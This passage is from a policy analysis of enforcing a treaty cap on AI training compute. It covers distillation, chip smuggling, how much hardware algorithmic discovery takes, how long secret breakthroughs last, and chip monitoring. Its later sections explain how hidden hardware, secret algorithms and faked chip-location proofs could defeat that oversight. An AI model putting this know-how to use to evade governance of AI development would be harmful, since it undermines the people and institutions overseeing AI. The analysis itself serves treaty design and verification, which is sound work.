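Developers can get around a hardware limit through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger model that was trained on someone else's hardware. They can do this without breaking any export rule on chips, although AI companies usually forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers come from Anthropic's records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with all three laboratories. They also do not measure how much the exchanges improved any model.

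If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but it could be very useful in the later stages of training, when developers use a relatively small number of good examples to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. The copier would still need a capable base model and the hardware to train it.

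Distillation can also make it hard to tell why a laboratory succeeded. If a laboratory with few known chips releases an excellent model, it may have found a better algorithm, copied a rival's outputs, or trained on hidden hardware. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies and DeepSeek already disagree about which chips the company used. Under a treaty, inspectors who wrongly blamed distillation might keep a compute cap that a secret breakthrough had made obsolete. If they suspected a breakthrough when the cause was smuggling, they might tighten limits on everyone else and leave the hidden cluster running.

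### Hidden hardware and secret algorithms

Smuggling can make a strict limit on chips work more like a tax. Suppose smuggled chips cost 50% more than legal ones and are available in any quantity. A developer with a fixed budget then gets two-thirds as many chips, and a 1.5× efficiency gain makes up the difference. At the slowest published rate of progress, 3× a year, that gain takes less than five months. A developer facing a shortage this small has little reason to bet on an unusual breakthrough.

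Real smuggling is less reliable than this, because shipments get seized and the supply may run out. It may therefore replace only part of the lost compute. In the earlier test, a cap that cut effective compute from 100 units to 25 raised the reward for efficiency research from 1 to 4 for a developer whose value curve levels off at 10. If smuggling brings that developer back up to 50 units, the reward falls to 2. With the logarithmic curve, the reward doesn't change. With the square-root curve, it rises from 2.5 to about 3.5, because the developer has more hardware on which to use any improvement. Illicit hardware thus reduces the incentive for efficiency research only where the cap had raised it.

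Hidden hardware has a more certain effect on the size of the secret breakthrough a violator needs, because ten times as much hardware means the breakthrough can be ten times smaller. The next table uses the earlier example of a dangerous model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. It assumes the violator trains for one year at half the chips' theoretical speed, using 8-bit arithmetic on the H100s and 16-bit on the older A100s.

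| Hidden hardware | Efficiency gain needed | Years of ordinary progress at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the draft treaty's cluster limit | 200× | 4.8 |
| 400 A100s, the alleged exports in the Florida case | About 50× | 3.6 |
| 1,000 H100s | About 3× | 1.1 |
| 5,800 H100s, the value of the Gatekeeper shipments | None | 0 |

A violator with sixteen chips would need an unprecedented breakthrough. One with a thousand could wait for a year of ordinary progress, or use a private method no more remarkable than the transformer. One with as many chips as the Gatekeeper money could buy would need no algorithmic advance. Even the hardware in the Florida case could reach the draft treaty's prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about six months.

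The effect of a given amount of smuggling therefore depends on the regime. An extra 5,800 chips hardly affect the balance between American and Chinese laboratories when 900,000 sales have been approved. Under a treaty cap, a single project using that many smuggled chips could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

Fewer chips may be smuggled under a treaty than are smuggled today. Companies in most countries can now buy advanced chips, so a large order for a data centre in Malaysia is not unusual. If every legal owner had to declare its chips and manufacturers made few new ones, the same order would attract much more attention. Lawmakers are already pressing for chips that can confirm their own location. These measures would do little about hardware that had disappeared before the treaty began.

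Acquiring hardware also risks exposing a secret in ways that research does not. The US cases involved brokers, warehouse workers, inspectors and bank transfers, and in the Thailand case the suppliers went to the authorities. At Sastry and colleagues' figure for power consumption, 5,800 H100s would draw about 7 megawatts before cooling. A violator with a very good algorithm could avoid most of this exposure by buying fewer chips.

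## How much hardware the discovery of better algorithms takes

A project that wants to buy few chips has to both discover and use its better algorithm on a small cluster. Its researchers have to get an idea to work in a small experiment, check that it still helps in larger models, and then train the dangerous model. These three steps take very different amounts of compute.

Take eight H100s running at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed of 990 trillion operations a second. Together they perform

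8 × 0.4 × 990 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP a second

or about 10^23 FLOP a year. (The earlier figure of 5 × 10^23 a year was for sixteen H100s using faster 8-bit arithmetic.) The table shows how long some typical jobs would take. The figures for the two published studies come from Barnett.

| Job | FLOP | Time on 8 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments in the 2017 transformer paper | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours | Under 2 minutes |
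| A larger experiment | 10^21 | 3.7 days | 42 minutes |
| Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to scale up language models | 10^23 | 1 year | 3 days |
| A training run at the draft treaty's cap | 10^24 | 10 years | 1 month |
| The dangerous model in the earlier example | 10^26 | 1,000 years | 8 years |

Eight chips are plenty for small experiments and just about enough for one serious study at larger scale. They could train the dangerous model within a year only if the new algorithm cut the required compute about a thousandfold.

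### What published innovations cost

The best evidence on how much hardware it takes to discover better algorithms is Barnett's 2025 study of 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for every model the researchers trained in the original paper, and recorded the speed of their hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

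Eighteen of the 36 innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP to discover. Nine of these took a negligible amount, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so a researcher can test them without training a whole model. Barnett concludes that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36. A limit of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half.

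The eight-chip result is less certain because Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations. Thirteen of those used less than eight H100s' worth of hardware. Most of the innovations without hardware figures took more than 10^22 FLOP, which suggests that they ran on larger clusters. The share of all the innovations that needed less than eight H100s' worth of hardware may therefore be well below half.

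However, many of the innovations that used more hardware would be of little use to a small project. Nine of the 23 are methods for spreading a training run over many chips, so researchers needed many chips to test them. Testing one of them took the equivalent of about 485 H100s. Twelve of the other 14 innovations used the equivalent of eight H100s or fewer.

Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable, but half of them could account for much more or much less than half of the total efficiency gain. The transformer is in the half that needed less compute, while DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s more than a year.

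Published experiments have also grown. Leaving out innovations that used negligible FLOP, Barnett found that compute per innovation rose 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.86 to 3.38. The speed of the hardware used rose 2.14-fold a year, with a range of 1.44 to 2.76. Chip speed per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must have been spending more. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, a computation that would take a decade on eight H100s.

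These trends reflect what researchers used, which may be more than they needed, because experiments grew as larger clusters became available. Barnett therefore doubts that compute and hardware caps alone would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though he thinks caps near the projected 2028 levels might slow it. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute and hardware used for frontier models in 2025.

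Barnett's totals leave out experiments that failed before the published ones worked. If a team tries ten ideas at 10^21 FLOP each and one succeeds, the discovery takes 10^22 FLOP, or 37 days on eight H100s instead of four days. If one idea in a hundred succeeds, the same hardware needs about a year. Nobody has published a reliable failure rate for frontier laboratories, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out.

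The totals also leave out later work to confirm that an idea is useful in practice. The experiments in a 2022 paper on 8-bit number formats took 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Barnett. One of DeepSeek's later tests of 8-bit training, on a model closer to the size of V3, took at least twenty times as much. Eight H100s would need about 20 days for the paper's experiments and more than a year for DeepSeek's test.

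The estimate could be too high or too low because of what it omits. Barnett could not include unpublished methods from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which may have required far larger experiments. He also left out post-training, where experiments have usually needed less compute, although developers now use more compute for it than they once did.

### Whether small experiments can be trusted

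Scher notes that small experiments can mislead researchers about what will work in a large model. For example, in 2020, researchers at OpenAI studied small models and wrongly concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model and relatively little on more text. The Chinchilla study later found that developers should increase both in equal proportion.

*Chinchilla*, which corrected OpenAI's earlier advice on balancing model size and training data, took about 10^23 FLOP, or about a year on eight H100s. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the older advice wasted little compute at the scales OpenAI had tested, but at the scale of typical notable models in 2023, the newer advice cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7. Later researchers blamed the error partly on the small size of OpenAI's models and partly on mistakes in how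 the team set up and counted its experiments. A careful small project might have avoided those mistakes.

In the same paper, Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. They trained versions of both with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the advantage was 352-fold, even for an early version of the transformer.

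The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the logarithmic efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They estimate that all the innovations they considered improved efficiency by a factor of less than 100 at small scales and more than 3,000 at 2023 compute budgets. The larger figure depends heavily on extending trends from tiny models, and the researchers acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

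They conclude that large developers gain more from new algorithms, and that limits on compute could make the best ones harder to find. Their experiments support the first conclusion better than the second. The transformer was already clearly better in models more than 20,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and its lead visibly grew with model size, so a small project could have seen that it was worth pursuing.

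A method that helps large models but makes small ones worse would be much harder to find. Sanderson and colleagues tried to test for this by training two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They compared how many training steps modified and unmodified models needed to reach the same accuracy. In the table, a value of 2 means the modification halved the training compute needed, and a value below 1 means it made training less efficient.

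| Modification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps values inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the order of words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs | 0.67 | 0.93 |
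| Sparse attention, which considers only part of the earlier text | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Training efficiency is a poor test of multi-query and sparse attention. Multi-query attention is mainly a way to run finished models faster, and its original 2019 paper reported a twelvefold speedup in one part of text generation with almost no change in training time. Sparse attention is most useful for very long texts. A researcher who tried either method only on the smaller model might have rejected it. But neither had become a clear improvement at 110 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much they help at large scale.

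The combined gain in the table's third row fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues classify these methods as "compute-independent", meaning that they help at every scale, but a small project could still badly overestimate how much they would help in a large model. The tests covered only two model sizes and the training runs stopped early, so it is unclear whether the gain would keep shrinking.

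The gains from different improvements can also overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the gains from individual changes predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but a model with all the changes achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement. Researchers who tested each idea separately would therefore need further experiments to measure the combined gain.

Josephson argues that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate". Barnett's figure for the transformer contradicts the claim about development. Sanderson and colleagues themselves say that researchers may first find such methods in small experiments, and that "compute-dependent" refers to the scale at which the methods help most. Josephson's claim about validation is more plausible, since validation may take dozens or hundreds of H100s.

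A project without that much hardware can train a series of models and extrapolate. For example, it could train one model at each of 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP with the old method, then repeat the series with the new one. Both series together would take 81 days on eight H100s. If the new method's advantage held steady or grew along the series, the project would have some reason to expect the advantage to continue at larger scales.

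OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. By that standard, a series of training runs that ends at 10^22 FLOP could support predictions up to about 10^25 FLOP. But OpenAI already understood the design it was scaling up, whereas a radically new algorithm could break down in ways nobody had seen.

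How much testing a project needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A company with thousands of chips can abandon a failed training run after a few weeks. A hidden project might need most of a year to find out that its algorithm doesn't scale, and the risk of detection would grow during that time. Small projects therefore have more reason to test carefully but less hardware to test with.

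### Replacing researchers with AI

AI systems that do research could reduce the number of people a covert project has to recruit and trust. But those systems also need chips to run on. If a project with eight H100s uses four of them to run AI systems, each experiment on the other four takes twice as long.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an economic model to separate two ways that better AI can ease this trade-off. More efficient AI supplies more research labour from the same chips, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, more AI labour helps less if the remaining human tasks delay the work. The economic model leaves out the compute used for experiments, though the paper notes that this could be the bottleneck.

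Whether the need for experiments would slow automated research is disputed. Sceptics argue that researchers can't work out which algorithms are best by thought alone, so even a million automated researchers would have to wait for experimental results. New ideas also become harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last. Economists' estimates of how well labour replaces capital in other industries imply that unlimited labour with fixed compute would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of between 2 and 100.

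In his Forethought essay on this question, Tom Davidson says he thinks most of those estimates are too low for AI research. They are based on roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Good researchers can also get more from a given amount of compute by designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments at any given level of capability.

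A sceptic could argue that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which keep growing. Davidson answers that the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of experiments of that size the world can run has fallen. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down during that time. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but the number of researchers also grew quickly, by two to three times a year at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. The extra people may have made up for a real shortage of large experiments.

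Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that automated research raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. If this happened and the gain applied at every scale, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^21, or less than four days on eight H100s. A large laboratory would probably make the discoveries, but a small project that obtained them would no longer need a large cluster to train such a model. If the gains grew with scale, as the transformer's did, the small project would benefit much less.

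*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. It used data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, labour and compute are good substitutes.

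The first model gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, well above one, which would make compute a weak constraint. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

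We can't tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute. They applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

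### The laboratories' figures for 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects a few newer measurements that AI companies have released. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI labour has become a serious use of research hardware, but its effect on experiments depends on the starting share. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect them, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would take up half of the hardware.

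Anthropic staff reported productivity gains of roughly fourfold, according to the company's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. According to Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues consider the size of these gains hard to interpret, though the trend is clearly upwards.

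None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms are improving. An engineer who writes code eight times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish. The most useful comparison would be between a laboratory's gain in research labour and its gain in algorithmic progress. If labour quadrupled and progress barely changed, a likely reason would be that experiments were limiting it.

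Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how useful AI would have to be for its own progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing threefold a year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also take it that efficiency has to rise by a factor of 2.7 to add 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. For progress to keep accelerating, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by more than

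1/6.5 ≈ 15%

They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived. They describe the calculation as very uncertain and think the effect has been getting stronger. A growing shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the effect, because each improvement in AI would then add less to research.

These estimates all concern companies with enormous clusters. Suppose such a company has 100,000 H100s for research and a hidden project has sixteen. In the version of Davidson's model where unlimited labour speeds up progress at most 32-fold, the hidden project could reach only

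32 × 16/100,000 ≈ 0.5%

of the company's present pace, even with unlimited AI researchers. Sixteen chips couldn't run unlimited AI researchers anyway, and they would have no time left for experiments if they tried.

This calculation extrapolates the formula far beyond any data, which Davidson warns against. It also describes average progress, whereas a hidden project might get lucky with a single idea. The project could read everything other researchers published and use its own chips only for the work it wanted to keep secret. With eight H100s, it could run almost a hundred experiments of 10^21 FLOP in a year. If one of them showed a large gain, the project would still have to find enough hardware to test it properly and train the model.

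## How long an algorithmic breakthrough stays secret

A covert project that finds a better algorithm needs time to use it and is safer if nobody else knows what the algorithm can do. An authority can lower a compute cap after a published advance, but it won't know when a secret one has left the cap too high.

How long the secret has to last depends on the project's hardware. The dangerous model in the earlier example takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods, or 10^25 with a method ten times as efficient. A thousand hidden H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four months, but sixteen would need twenty years.

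### Two secrets in cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that need, because the recipient hands out a key that only locks messages and keeps the one that unlocks them. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recounts that he had thought it impossible until he read a wartime telephone company report containing a counterexample. His colleague Clifford Cocks wrote up a practical method on 20 November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson wrote up a second method two months later.

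Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, publicly presented the same idea in June 1976. They did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In April 1977, three MIT researchers described the RSA algorithm, which is essentially Cocks's method. The idea therefore stayed secret for 6.4 years, and Cocks's method for 3.4 years.

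GCHQ said nothing for another twenty years. By 1982, the only secret left was who had been first. Diffie met Ellis that year, but Ellis told him only that "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. GCHQ was about to go public in 1987, but changed its mind when a retired intelligence officer published an embarrassing memoir, *Spycatcher*, according to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. It put the first of six papers online on 16 December 1997, according to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*.

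Knowing that a solution exists seems to make it much easier to find. Singh reports that Cocks and Williamson each took less than an hour to find one once they heard of Ellis's idea, although others at GCHQ had failed for years. Outside GCHQ, RSA came only ten months after Diffie and Hellman's first paper.

The other secret, differential cryptanalysis, lasted longer. This technique breaks ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the differences carry through. The unknown key partly cancels out of the comparison, so patterns in the differences can reveal it. An IBM team knew the technique by 1974 and designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became a US standard in 1977, to resist it. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that IBM kept its reasoning secret after discussions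 with the US National Security Agency (NSA), because disclosure would have revealed the technique and weakened the American lead in cryptography.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying differential cryptanalysis independently in 1988. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir published their own papers soon after. The gap was 14 years if it ends with rediscovery, or 16 if it ends with publication.

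During that time, anyone could read the complete DES algorithm. Outsiders worked out several of its design rules by reverse engineering, but many of them suspected that the design hid a weakness, when its secret features actually made the cipher stronger. A developer could likewise release an AI model without making it obvious how it trained the model so cheaply.

Two cases cannot establish how long secrets usually last. Nobody can count the secrets that agencies still hold, and people rarely write histories of discoveries that leak within weeks.

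AI research also differs from these cases in ways that could shorten or lengthen the time a breakthrough stays secret. Cocks needed no equipment, whereas an AI researcher has to run experiments. A large experiment involves engineers, data-centre staff and records, which makes the secret harder to keep. But outsiders also need experiments to rediscover the breakthrough, which could take them longer than working out a good idea on paper.

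### From o1 to R1

The best-known recent test of secrecy in AI began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed the general approach, large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The training improved the model's "chain of thought", the working it writes out before it answers. Its charts showed that results improved with more training and more time to think.

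OpenAI did not publish the algorithm behind o1. It also hid the model's raw chains of thought from users, partly for "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interprets this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on them.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025 (Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months* (2025)), 130 days after o1-preview. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much.

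The 130 days are the time between two announcements, and the secret itself could have lasted longer or shorter. OpenAI presumably had the method working for a while before September, and DeepSeek had its version working before January. Epoch AI also mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, most of what OpenAI had kept secret was that the approach worked.

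DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled them, but gave no details. Tunstall, an outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, could not rule this out, but said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggest DeepSeek's recipe works well enough without OpenAI's outputs. R1 is therefore reasonable evidence of reconstruction, but not proof.

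AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Academics who knew only the outline of its design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI's figures imply that training RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about two days on eight H100s using 8-bit arithmetic. The experiments that led up to it would have taken more compute.

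| Discovery | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis's proof, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6.4 years | Nothing |
| Cocks's cipher | November 1973 | RSA, April 1977 | 3.4 years | Nothing until 1976, then the general idea |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham, Shamir and Murphy, 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years | A cipher designed to resist it |
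| AlphaFold 2 | Its unveiling | RoseTTAFold | 7 months | The results and an outline of the design |
| OpenAI's reasoning method | o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 130 days | The results and the general approach |

The two AI intervals are much shorter, but they start when the developers made their results public, whereas the cryptographic intervals start at the discovery. A covert project would not announce its results, so its secret could last much longer than o1's.

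Even a secret kept only as long as o1's, 130 days, could give a well-equipped violator enough time, since a thousand H100s would need slightly less than that in the example. If someone else published the breakthrough, the authority would learn that such a training run had become possible, but publication would not stop a run already under way on hidden chips.

### The lag of open models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide a broader measure of how long leading developers stay ahead. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag for each day by taking the best open model available and finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the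 closed model's. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a three-month lag.

The lag also depends on the test. It was about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* concludes that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public tests. The true lag may therefore be closer to seven or eight months than to four.

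This lag measures how long others take to reach the same capability, which may differ from how long the secret lasts because they may get there another way. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and the model that did so was Meta's Llama 3 405B. Training it took roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the estimate for GPT-4, so Meta could have matched OpenAI without learning any of its secrets.

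A more recent pair of models is better evidence about efficiency. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Ordinary efficiency gains of 3× to 10× a year would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 to 3 in that time. If the estimates are right, Moonshot must have had unusually good methods or help from distillation. It nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on much less compute, despite whatever OpenAI kept secret about GPT-5's training.

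*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues more broadly that no lead in AI lasts, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. All of these comparisons leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A breakthrough used only inside a laboratory would not affect the measured lag.

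### How secrets get out

Some secrets leak because researchers gossip or move between companies, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of people involved. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a team of 20 has an 18% chance of a leak that year and a team of 200 has an 87% chance. The 1% is illustrative, and is probably too high for an intelligence agency and too low for a company whose staff change jobs freely. People running a covert project therefore have a strong reason to keep it small.

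An algorithm can spread through theft without becoming public. The essential idea may fit on a few pages, so a thief has much less to copy than with a model's weights. A state that stole a method from a rival's secret programme would have good reason to keep it secret, since disclosure would end its advantage and might expose its source. Nobody knows how common such thefts are, because successful ones are the least likely to be discovered.

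Publication is the most useful way for a regulator to learn of a breakthrough, but the leading companies now publish selectively. OpenAI's announcement of o1 contained detailed test results but not enough information to repeat the training. Epoch AI's table of models has no training-compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three leading closed models from the first half of 2026. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a better score came from a better algorithm or a bigger training run.

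Some developers have become less open with their model weights, and others more open. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Meta's chief executive championed open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed releases while saying it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with R1. These examples concern only weights, and a company can publish a model's weights without explaining how it was trained, or describe a method without releasing the weights.

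Outsiders can also learn from a product. They can see what a closed model does, and they can distil it, which copies some of its abilities without revealing the method behind them. A covert state programme that never offered its model to the public would give them no product to learn from.

That leaves independent discovery, which ended both cryptographic secrets. How soon it happens depends on how many capable people are looking. If a ban cut research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, as Scher guesses, and the time to rediscovery is inversely proportional to effort, a secret that would last one year today would last between ten and a hundred years. The proportionality is crude, and the upper figure is hard to take literally in a field that changes this fast. But a research ban would reduce both the chance of a breakthrough and the chance that someone honest would rediscover it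 and warn the authority. Researchers working secretly for the authority could partly make up for the loss of honest rediscovery.

### One holder or many

When a breakthrough leaks, the authority learns that its limit is too high, but other people also gain the means to exploit the mistake. Before the tenfold breakthrough in the example, a violator would need about 3,200 hidden H100s to train the dangerous model in a year. Afterwards, anyone who knows the method needs about 320. A leak therefore makes every group with a few hundred hidden chips a potential violator, where previously only the state holding the secret could benefit.

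Suppose a single holder has a 20% chance of building the model. If the method leaks to 100 groups with enough hardware, and each independently has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Better enforcement after the leak might halve each group's chance, but the total would still be 39%. With ten groups at that halved chance, the total would be only 5%, so the leak would lower the risk from the original 20%, provided that the same enforcement also stopped the original holder. The outcome depends largely on how much hidden hardware exists and who owns it.

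The authority can reset some limits more easily than others. If a leaked breakthrough made training ten times more efficient, the authority could restore its margin by lowering the cap on training runs from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. Lowering the draft treaty's cluster limit to match would take it from sixteen H100s (about $500,000 of hardware) to fewer than two (about $50,000). Far more people own that much hardware, and inspectors would have to find them all. If the gain were two-hundredfold, even existing clusters just below the limit could train the model in a year.

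A breakthrough that leaks weakens reporting thresholds and export controls much less than one that stays secret, because the developers with the most chips can adopt the method too and stay ahead.

The best outcome for a treaty cap is that only the authority learns of the breakthrough, for example from a whistleblower inside the project or from tests that reveal a model's unexplained abilities. The worst is that the method spreads secretly among several violators without the authority knowing, as might happen after a theft.

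Even an authority that knew about a breakthrough would struggle to keep it secret once it acted. If it suddenly cut its compute cap to a tenth, researchers everywhere could guess that someone had found a tenfold improvement. The cut would not reveal the method, but this kind of clue seems to have helped Cocks and Williamson. An authority could hide the reason by lowering its cap on a regular schedule and with a generous margin, so that no single cut would stand out.

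## What compute monitoring can detect

If nobody leaks or publishes a breakthrough, an authority can learn of it only through its own monitoring. Most monitoring proposals focus on hardware. They would record how many chips exist, where they are and how heavily they are used, and a better algorithm changes none of these. On a power meter, a run that uses a secret method looks the same as any other, except that it ends sooner.

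Ansari sorted twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness, from those that companies could use now to those that exist only as ideas. The table draws on those ratings and later events.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness | What it could reveal about secret algorithm research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Companies hold the records, but no worldwide register exists | Who has enough hardware to exploit a discovery |
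| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Early commercial use | Chips that have gone missing |
| Power and heat | Large groups of running machines | Usable now for large sites | Nothing about small experiments |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents chips and for how long | Billing records exist, identity checks are partly in force | Customers worth a closer look |
| Chip-use verification | Whether known chips ran the declared jobs | Mostly needs years of development | The training code, if owners have to submit it |

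### Counting and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because covert data centres may be hard to find and only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could start at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

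Even a very accurate count of AI chips can miss enough of them to support a lot of research. Suppose manufacturers have sold five million chips and inspectors account for 99.9% of them. The missing 5,000 would make 625 clusters of eight, though some will be broken or scrapped. Inspectors also need proof that each machine is genuine, as the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case shows.

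Location checks could help with both problems. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because its owner can delay the reply. A server in Singapore could receive a reply from Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, in as little as 2 milliseconds, while one from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17.

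The proof of identity depends on a secret key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A chip with no network connection can't reply, so the authority learns only that the chip is missing.

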